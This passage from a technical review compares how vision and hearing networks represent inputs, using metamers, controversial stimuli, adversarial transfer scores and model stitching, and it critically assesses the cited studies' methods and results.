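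For images, they ran the inversion loop from faint grey noise for 24,000 steps, with no budget and no penalty on unnatural images. The loss was the same relative distance that Jones's code minimises. If two images match at one layer, they also match at every later layer, because later layers receive only that layer's output. The set of possible metamers can therefore grow but not shrink with depth. Earlier layers can still respond differently to the two images.

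Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if it passed two checks. The match had to be far closer than for random pairs of natural images or sounds on three measures, and the source network had to give the metamer the same label as the original. Poor matches are therefore unlikely to explain their results, though they may explain the results of several other experiments with inverted images.

### Recognition by people

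The vision experiments used 400 ImageNet photos, 25 from each of 16 everyday categories such as dog, chair and clock. Participants saw a photo or a metamer for 0.3 seconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked one of 16 category icons. The score was the share of correct answers, which would be 6.25% from guessing. Each participant saw only one version of each image, so nobody could recognise a metamer from having seen its photo. The analysis covered 270 people in twelve experiments, most with about 20 participants.

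In the hearing experiments, 120 people listened to two-second clips of speech and chose which of 793 words they heard in the middle of each clip. The networks did the same task. Their first stage converted the sound into a cochleagram, a representation modelled on the inner ear that shows the energy in each frequency band over time, and a convolutional network then processed it.

People could usually recognise metamers from early layers, which closely resembled the originals. Recognition fell with depth for all ten ordinary vision networks in the main comparison. It was near chance at the last layers, where many metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers to these images showed no reliable pattern. Recognition of the sounds also fell sharply with depth. Results were similar for networks trained without labels and for networks trained on images with altered textures to make them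 rely more on shape.

### Recognition by other networks

Feather and colleagues then gave each network's metamers to all the other networks for the same sense and counted the correct labels. The 28 networks given an ordinary ResNet-50's metamers generally failed to label the late-layer ones correctly. They did no better with metamers from networks trained without labels.

If a destination network ignored every change that the source network ignores, it would label the metamer as it labels the photo. Most destination networks labeled the two differently, so Feather and colleagues conclude that the source network has idiosyncratic invariances, meaning that it ignores changes that other networks respond to. Small patterns in the metamer could instead have misled the destination networks, as they easily mislead ordinary classifiers. This is less likely because such patterns rarely mislead people,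 who couldn't find the object either.

The networks may still have features in common. The program can match a layer largely through patterns that only the source network responds to, as with the tail detector that also responded to a faint pixel pattern. The metamer then contains no visible dog, even if every network would respond to one.

People and other networks tended to recognise the same metamers. Feather and colleagues compared average human recognition with average network recognition for 219 layers of vision networks and 144 layers of hearing networks, and found a strong correlation for both. Part of this correlation must come from depth. Early-layer metamers look like the original photo, so every observer does well on them, and many late-layer metamers look like noise, so every observer does badly. Comparing layers at the same depth would be more informative. But depth is probably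 not the only cause, because some changes to a network's training or design made its metamers easier for both people and other networks to recognise at the same layers.

These averages cannot show whether some pairs of networks have more in common than others. Ono and colleagues found that the specific pairing of design families mattered little. Accounting for each family's general tendencies reduced the squared error in predicting transfer for new photos from 0.085 to 0.060. Adding the specific pair reduced it only to 0.056, though this small improvement appeared in all twelve test conditions.

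### The effect of adversarial training

Adversarially training a network made its late-layer metamers easier for both people and other networks to recognise. Training on random changes of the same size did not help people in the same way. People still recognised late-layer metamers from adversarially trained networks less well than natural photos.

Feather and colleagues infer that adversarial training removes some of a network's idiosyncratic invariances. If it had replaced them with new ones that other networks lacked, the metamers would not have transferred better. The inference is reasonable, but it does not establish that robust networks use the same features as one another. They point out that a model that copied its input would pass their test, since its only metamer is the original photo. A network can therefore produce metamers that every observer recognises by discarding very little,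 just as the linear network that used every coordinate produced matches that transferred everywhere.

A network's robustness was a poor predictor of how recognisable its metamers were. The rank correlation between the two was 0.73 across 26 vision networks, but this mostly reflected the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31, which was not statistically significant.

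Two modified versions of AlexNet show the difference more directly. One blurs its activations before downsampling them, which keeps fine detail from turning into false coarse patterns. The other starts with fixed filters modelled on the primate visual cortex and was trained with noise added to their output. The two were about equally robust to ordinary adversarial attacks, and both resisted the representation-targeted attacks of Sabour and colleagues better than the standard AlexNet did. But people recognised the blurring network's metamers much more often, and its middle-layer metamers also transferred better to other networks. Bounded attacks and metamers can therefore rank the same networks differently, so an experimenter can't substitute one for the other.

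### Matching several networks at once

If late-layer metamers fail because of one network's quirks, matching several networks at once should help. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this on ImageNet classifiers in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*. Their program takes ten steps toward a match in one network, then moves on to the next, cycling through the networks for 40,000 steps in total. They then measured how often about 25 other networks gave the image the right label.

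Metamers made with a group of four convolutional networks, or with a group of robust convolutional networks, remained recognisable to other networks even at late layers. Lukas and colleagues report average late-layer recognition of about 42%, compared with less than 20% for most of their earlier attempts. They interpret the improvement as a sign that the method favours what the networks share over what is specific to each.

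A simpler possibility is that a group of networks produces better metamers because together they respond to more of the photo, not because they respond to the same parts of it. In the earlier linear example, network A reads coordinates 1 and 2, and network B reads coordinates 2 and 3. Matching the target in both networks restores all three coordinates, so the match transfers to any network, even though A and B share only one coordinate. Comparing groups of similar networks with groups of very different ones would help separate these explanations.

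Results for transformers were worse. Images from a group of four ordinary transformers looked unnatural and transferred poorly. Images from a group of four robust transformers looked natural, but other networks often mislabelled them. Evidently, an image can look natural and still transfer poorly, although Lukas and colleagues judged appearance using automatic measures and examples and did not run an experiment with people.

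### How the loss changes the result

Researchers who inverted networks in different ways had reached conflicting conclusions about whether late layers are insensitive to the same image changes as people. In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda and colleagues traced much of the conflict to the loss used to make the images. They inverted the same networks with three losses. The plain loss measures only the distance between the image's representation and the target's. The "human-leaning" loss adds a penalty like Mahendran and Vedaldi's on fine-grained noise, along with other constraints that make images easier to interpret. The adversarial loss adds to the plain loss a reward for images that look unlike the target.

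Nanda and colleagues tested whether the finished image looked more like the target or the noise it started from. Three people judged each set of plain images. For all three losses, the researchers also used LPIPS. This automatic measure compares two images through the activations of a trained network and roughly follows human judgements of similarity. The table gives the percentage of images judged closer to the target. The robust networks had ε = 1 on CIFAR-10 and ε = 3 on ImageNet.

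| Network | People, plain | LPIPS, plain | LPIPS, human-leaning | LPIPS, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust ResNet18 | 96.0 | 63.3 | 79.0 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, robust VGG16 | 38.8 | 0.3 | 41.4 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary ResNet18 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 21.1 | 1.3 |
| ImageNet, robust ResNet50 | 99.5 | 51.0 | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet50 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 16.3 | 0.0 |

With the human-leaning loss, the ordinary networks appear to share some invariances with people, and the gap between the two robust CIFAR-10 networks shrinks from 63 points to 38. The networks themselves haven't changed, so some of the resemblance must come from the penalty. Similarly, when Feather and colleagues added a smoothness penalty to metamers from an ordinary AlexNet, people recognised more of them, but still fewer than those from an adversarially trained AlexNet.

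The same problem arises when another network judges the images. A penalty that favours natural-looking images may add content that the destination network can use but the source network did not require. Transfer would then rise without any change in what the two networks share. The plain loss avoids this, which is a good reason to prefer it for comparing networks.

The near-zero scores in the last column are harder to interpret because the adversarial loss uses LPIPS to push the image away from the target, and the scores are also computed with LPIPS. The search may partly have found weaknesses in LPIPS, which is itself a neural network. The published examples do look unlike their targets, but no panel of people judged these images. As with the adversarial version of STIR, the scores describe the worst image a search can find, not a typical one.

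The results also depend on the task judges are given. People matched 99.5% of the robust ImageNet ResNet50's images to their targets, while Feather and colleagues found, seemingly in conflict, that metamers from robust networks remain hard to recognise. Choosing between a photo and random noise is much easier than naming an object after seeing it for 0.3 seconds, and a few correct colours and outlines could be enough for the first task but not the second.

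The results for the two robust CIFAR-10 networks are also relevant to the idea that robust networks of different designs converge. The ResNet18 and the VGG16 had similar accuracy under attack (50.9% and 48.4%), yet people matched 96.0% of the ResNet18's images and only 38.8% of the VGG16's. Similarly robust networks can evidently differ widely in what they ignore. On ImageNet, people matched 95.5% of a robust VGG16's images, so the VGG16 design does not always lead to a low match rate.

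### Images that make two networks disagree

A metamer may happen to miss the differences between two networks. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, searched for the differences directly, by making images that two classifiers label differently and asking people which label is right. To make network A output "7" and network B output "3", their program starts from noise and maximises the smallest of four numbers:

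min { p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) }

Here p_A(7) is the probability that A assigns to the image containing a 7. If A gives 0.9 for "7" and 0.1 for "3", and B gives 0.8 for "3" and 0.05 for "7", the score is 0.8. At least one network must be wrong about an image with a high score, whatever the right answer is. A high score also shows that whatever A treats as evidence of a 7 does not lead B to classify the image as a 7, and the same holds for B's evidence of a 3 and A's classification.

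Golan and colleagues compared nine classifiers of handwritten digits, using 720 controversial images and 30 people. They also compared seven CIFAR-10 classifiers, using two sets of 420 controversial images and 60 people. Participants rated how likely each class was to be present. When both classifiers were trained ordinarily, the images were usually meaningless to people. Each network was responding to patterns that neither people nor the other network treated the same way. When one classifier was adversarially trained against ℓ2 changes, the digit images contained traces of recognisable digits, and people tended to agree with that classifier.

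Overall, the classifiers that best predicted people's answers had learned what images of each class look like as well as how to tell the classes apart. No classifier predicted a person's answers as well as other people's answers did. On ordinary CIFAR-10 photos alone, a standard VGG-16 predicted people's answers best, so the classifiers' ranking differed between photos and controversial images.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, extended the method to four robust ImageNet classifiers, two of them convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L). In earlier work, pairs of robust networks had often produced images that people couldn't recognise. To avoid this, Reznik and colleagues searched the inputs of BigGAN, a network that generates realistic images, instead of changing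 pixels directly. They made 1,008 images, covering every pair of networks and every ordered pair from eight classes. Ten people then judged each image by choosing between its two classes.

People agreed with each network on 48.6% to 51.3% of the images made to target it, about what guessing would give. The average across the four networks had to be 50%, because the two networks targeted by each image always choose opposite labels and every human answer agrees with exactly one of them. Only the differences between networks are therefore informative, and no network did clearly better than the others. If one of them had judged images as people do, people could have agreed with it on about 86% of its images.

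On images that targeted other networks, which are not subject to this constraint, the four networks agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Reznik and colleagues therefore suggest that much of the disagreement on targeted images is specific to the targeted network, in line with the idiosyncratic invariances that Feather and colleagues described.

They also tested 17 other robust networks on all the images:

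| Comparison | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Two people | 81.3% |
| A network and a person | 67.3% |
| Two networks | 67.2% |

Two robust networks thus agreed with each other about as often as a network agreed with a person. If every image had one correct class, which people chose 90% of the time and networks 72% of the time, independent errors would produce roughly the first two figures in the table, and two networks would agree on about 60% of the images. They actually agreed on 67.2%, which suggests that robust networks make some of the same mistakes, although differences in difficulty between images could also raise the figure.

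These results are further evidence against complete convergence among robust networks, but they concern the labels networks give to images chosen to cause disagreement. The networks might represent such an image similarly and differ only in their final classifiers. Klabunde and colleagues found that training new final classifiers made robust networks agree more often on ordinary photos. Doing the same for these networks and retesting them on the 1,008 images would indicate how much of the disagreement comes from the representations.

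## Do label transfer and network stitching give the same answer?

Neither label transfer nor network stitching always gives the same answer as representation-targeted attacks about which networks are alike. Both methods are simpler and don't require matching a whole representation. In label transfer, a researcher attacks each network and counts how often the altered photos also fool the other. In network stitching, a researcher joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of the other and tests whether the combination still works.

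### Label transfer as a similarity score

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, turned label transfer into a score called SAT. They take the photos that networks A and B both classify correctly and alter each one twice, once to fool A and once to fool B. Let p_AB be the percentage of photos altered to fool A that also fool B, and p_BA the percentage in the other direction. Then

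SAT(A, B) = ln max{ s, (p_AB + p_BA) / 2 }

where s is a small constant that keeps the logarithm defined when nothing transfers. An ordinary network compared with itself scores about ln 100, or 4.6, because a strong attack fools its own source nearly every time.

Hwang and colleagues scored every pair among 69 ImageNet classifiers, using 5,000 photos and a perturbation budget of 8/255. All 69 had accuracies between 79% and 83%, so differences in accuracy can explain little of the result. The choice of attack also seems to matter little, since AutoAttack scores for eight of the networks had a correlation of 0.98 with the original scores.

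The table converts the average scores back into percentages. Because the scores are logarithms, these are geometric means, which are lower than ordinary averages.

| Networks compared | Average SAT | Altered photos that fool the other network |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50s with different initial weights | 4.23 | 69% |
| ResNet-50s with different optimisation settings | 4.05 | 57% |
| ResNet-50s with different training methods | 3.27 | 26% |
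| The 69 designs | 2.73 | 15% |

Springer and colleagues concluded from a single ordinary source network that ordinary networks need not share many features. Here, every network was both a source and a destination. Ordinary networks with the same design and training method shared most of their weaknesses, while those with different designs usually shared few.

To find out which design choices mattered, Hwang and colleagues described each network by 13 components and trained a regression model to predict the scores from the differences between networks. The best predictor was the basic type of network, such as convolutional or transformer. The second best was the stem, the first layers that process the pixels. For example, ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network that begins by cutting the image into small patches, as transformers do, and its scores grouped it mostly with transformers.

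The ranking of components is less certain than the scores, because designers tend to choose certain components together. All the pure transformers in the set use the same type of normalisation and the same activation function, so the regression cannot cleanly separate their effects. Separating them would require pairs of networks that differ in only one component.

### What a label score can miss

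SAT counts any wrong label as a success, so an attack transfers even if one network labels an altered dog "wolf" and the other labels it "teapot". This probably doesn't distort the score much, because Hwang and colleagues found that the score rises with the number of photos on which both networks give the same wrong label. But as with any label test, the same wrong label from both networks does not show that the rest of their representations match.

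Averaging the transfer rates in the two directions also hides asymmetry. A pair with rates of 90% and 10% gets the same score as a pair with 50% both ways. In the linear examples, such an imbalance indicated that one network's features included the other's.

The score is hardest to interpret for robust networks because they resist the attack itself. If an attack fools its own source network on only 30% of photos, even an exact copy of that network would score ln 30, or 3.4. Five adversarially trained ResNet-18s averaged 3.15 on CIFAR-10, which seems to conflict with the evidence that robust networks are unusually alike but could be close to the maximum. Dividing each transfer rate by the attack's success rate on its source would make robust and ordinary pairs easier to compare.

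Hwang and colleagues also tested whether SAT predicts how much is gained by averaging the outputs of two networks. Averaging helps most when the networks make different mistakes, so pairs with low SAT should gain more. Across all 2,346 pairs, lower SAT did go with larger gains, but the correlation of −0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation.

### Predicting transfer from similarity

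If attacks transfer because networks share features, a good measure of similarity should predict which attacks transfer. In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Klause and Bunzel (2025) compared CKA scores on ordinary images with the success of 14 transferred attacks, using 20 convolutional ImageNet classifiers. They found no attack whose success correlated consistently with CKA across networks.

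Klause and Bunzel's data made a correlation hard to detect. Each CKA score was an average over all pairs of layers, including early layers paired with late ones, and the scores ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57. SqueezeNet and MNASNet scored as the most similar pair, even though they have different designs and other pairs came from the same family. They also tried a score limited to layers at similar depths, which identified families such as the VGGs and ResNets but predicted transfer no better.

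The success rates varied little too. Eight of the 14 attacks had average success rates of 92% to 94% on other networks. That is oddly higher than the average of 87% on the networks they were made for, so the two figures may be based on different definitions of success.

No symmetric score could fully predict these results, because success also depends on the direction of the attack. The old, simple AlexNet was often the best source and the hardest destination, while the much larger RegNet_X_32GF was often the worst source and always the easiest destination. An attack from AlexNet to RegNet has the same CKA score as one from RegNet to AlexNet, but a very different chance of success. Transfer therefore depends partly on how easy each network is to fool, regardless of what the two have in common.

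Klause and Bunzel had more success with a decision tree, a model that predicts by a series of yes-or-no splits. For targeted black-box attacks, which use only a network's outputs, 96% of its predictions were within one percentage point of the true success rate. For attacks that use gradients, only about 3% were that close. However, the success rates of black-box attacks hardly varied, so they were easy to predict. The tree also received the number of layers in each network, which nearly identifies the network, and the same networks appeared in its training and test data. It could therefore have learned how vulnerable each network is without using similarity. Testing it on networks absent from its training data would show whether it did.

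Dale, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Predicting the Success of Transfer-based Attacks by Quantifying Shared Feature Representations*, compared five convolutional networks geometrically. They reduced one network's representations of a dataset to a low-dimensional map, placed another network's representations on the same map, and measured the distance between the two sets of points. They report that attacks transferred more successfully when the distance was smaller, with a correlation of magnitude about 0.56.

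The direction of this result is in doubt. Dale and colleagues define a successful attack as one that leaves the destination with low accuracy, but in their main plot they treat high accuracy as success. By their own definition, a smaller distance went with less successful attacks, the opposite of their conclusion. The distance measure also compares the first unit of one network with the first unit of the other, and so on, although the order of units is arbitrary, so a copy of a network with its units shuffled could look completely different from the original.

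So neither study is strong evidence for or against a link between shared features and transfer. Experiments that change the networks are more informative. For example, in Stevinson and colleagues' experiments with small linear networks, transfer rose as the networks' internal arrangements became more alike.

### Joining two networks

Stitching tests a different kind of similarity. The early layers come from a front network A and the late layers from an end network B. Between them is a small new layer, the stitch, which translates A's activations into a form that B's late layers can use. The experimenter trains only the stitch and leaves both networks' weights fixed. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, measure the result by the stitching penalty:

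penalty = (lowest error of B_late(s(A_early(x))) over all stitches s) − (error of B)

A penalty near zero means that A's early layers can replace B's with almost no loss of accuracy.

Some translation is necessary because even a copy of B with its units in a different order would fail if plugged in directly. But the stitch has to be simple, or it could learn the task by itself. In convolutional networks, Bansal and colleagues use a layer that computes the same weighted sums of channels at every position in the image. As a control, they stitched the early layers of an untrained network to a trained one. The penalty was high, especially at deeper layers, so the stitch could not fully make up for the untrained layers. When they retrained all the late layers instead of just the stitch, the test could fail to distinguish trained early layers from random ones.

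Bansal and colleagues found that networks with different initial weights could use each other's early layers on CIFAR-10 and lose at most about 3 percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, stitching networks trained without labels to a network trained with labels lowered accuracy by at most about 5 points. CKA was much less consistent. For one such pair on CIFAR-10, it ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, while the loss in accuracy never exceeded 3 points.

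The results differ partly because the stitch can discard whatever the end network does not need. Adding 1,000 random-noise units to a representation lowers CKA, but a stitch can give those units a weight of zero. Stitching results also depend on direction, as transfer results do. Early layers from a wide network improved a narrower one, but the reverse did not work.

### Stitching ordinary and robust networks

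Ordinary and robust networks are also compatible if judged by accuracy alone. In *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, Balogh and Jelasity (2023) stitched ordinary and robust ResNet-18s together at eight depths, using networks trained on CIFAR-10. The stitched network was about as accurate as the two originals, or had an accuracy between theirs, whichever kind supplied the first layers.

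Robustness was much harder to preserve. With an ordinary front network, the combination lost all its robustness to AutoAttack after the first few layers. Even two robust networks lost robustness when joined in their first half. The same thing happened when Balogh and Jelasity joined a robust network to itself, so the loss does not show that the two networks' features were incompatible. The stitch was trained to maximise accuracy, and at most depths a single linear layer was enough to sacrifice robustness for accuracy.

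They therefore trained the stitch on adversarial images as well. Two robust networks stitched together then kept their accuracy and robustness at every depth, but combinations of ordinary and robust networks generally did not. When they trained the stitch only on adversarial images, some combinations gave nearly every photo the same label, which yields 10% accuracy under any attack.

The main exception was a robust front network joined to the last layers of an ordinary one, a combination that stayed robust. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that late layers are easy to exchange because they have already grouped the images by class, whatever features produced the groups. They tested this with a network trained on photos of house numbers. Its last layers could replace those of a CIFAR-10 network with little loss of accuracy, though the two networks had learned to recognise completely different things.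 The result supports their explanation and shows that a successful stitch near the output is weak evidence of shared features.

In the same experiments, images inverted through a combined network still resembled their targets when the front was robust and only the last layers came from an ordinary network. The visible content in images from robust networks therefore seems to depend on the earlier layers, although the evidence is a small set of examples.

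### One pair of networks, two answers

Stitching tests whether the front network's activations contain information that the end network can use after a learned translation. A representation-targeted attack tests whether the same changes to the image affect both networks. Their results differ when different patterns in the images carry the same information.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, built such a case from handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. They trained one network to classify the background colour and ignore the digit, and another to do the reverse. They then trained a stitch on images in which each digit had its own background colour, such as red for 0 and green for 1. With the colour network in front, the stitched network was more accurate on these images than the digit network alone, at every layer they tested.

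A simplified version shows why the attack would give the opposite answer. Let x₁ be the colour and x₂ the shape, both equal to 1 for a red 0 and −1 for a green 1. The colour network's only unit outputs x₁, and the digit network's only unit outputs x₂. Because x₁ and x₂ are equal in every image, a stitch that passes on x₁ unchanged gives the digit network's final layer the number it normally receives, so the two networks are perfectly compatible as measured by stitching.

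Suppose an attack starts from a green 1 at (−1, −1) and targets a red 0 at (1, 1). The smallest change that matches the target in the colour network is (2, 0), which turns the background red and leaves the digit unchanged. The digit network's unit stays at −1, so none of the match transfers. The two networks share no features, even though they contain the same information about these images.

Smith and colleagues also replaced the front network's activations with ten clusters of random numbers, one per class, and the digit network's late layers could still classify them. Any front network that separates the classes may therefore pass the stitching test, at least on simple tasks like this one.

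Label transfer can also succeed where stitching fails. If B's representation is a complicated nonlinear function of A's, every exact match in A transfers to B, but a linear stitch may be unable to translate between them.

### Stitching with matched images

Athanasiadis and colleagues combine the two tests by training the stitch on matched images, the IRIs of Nanda and colleagues. Their method has four steps:

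1. For each training photo x, alter random noise until the front network's activations at the joint match those for x. Call the result x′.
2. Run x′ through the complete end network and record its response.
3. Train the stitch so that the combined network gives the same response to x′.
4. Test the combined network on ordinary photos and measure how closely its class probabilities agree with the end network's.

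In the colour example, x′ has the right colour but a random shape. The colour network's output for x′ gives no information about the digit network's response, so the stitch cannot learn a useful translation. If the two networks responded to the same patterns, x′ would affect the end network as x does, and the stitch would also work on ordinary photos.

The targets in step 3 have to come from the end network. If the stitch were trained on the correct labels instead, replacing x with x′ would make almost no difference, because both images have the same label and nearly the same activations at the joint. Athanasiadis and colleagues used this to check how close the matches were. On CIFAR-10, stitches trained on labels performed about the same with photos as with matched images, which suggests that the matches were close enough.

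They then tried four front networks with one ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier as the end network: the same classifier, one with different initial weights, one trained mostly without labels, and one trained on photos with added coloured pixels that revealed the class. With standard stitching, even the coloured-pixel network appeared highly similar to the end network in its deep layers. With matched images, the coloured-pixel network's agreement quickly fell to chance, and the other three scored higher the more their training resembled the end network's.

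Training stitches on matched images also reduced a different kind of error, in which a stitch learns to use a pattern that neither network has learned to use. This can happen if some trace of the pattern remains in the front network's activations. When Athanasiadis and colleagues added class-revealing pixels only to the images used for stitching, standard stitches relied on those pixels, but stitches trained on matched images mostly did not.

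Ordinary and robust networks were less similar by this method than by standard stitching. This brings stitching closer to the results of Nanda and colleagues, who found that robust networks shared fewer invariances with ordinary networks than with other robust networks.

However, the method has some of the same weaknesses as the attack. The program may match the front network mainly through something the end network ignores, as with the tail detector that also responded to a faint pixel pattern. The stitch then learns a translation that fails on ordinary photos, so the score is low even if the networks share features.

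A low score can also mean that the stitch trained badly. When Athanasiadis and colleagues joined a large vision transformer to itself, one version of the method failed to find the perfect translation, which was to leave the activations unchanged. They recommend no single version, since each did well on some network designs, and note that no true similarity is known to check the scores against. Joining each network to itself first would at least show how high a score the method can reach.
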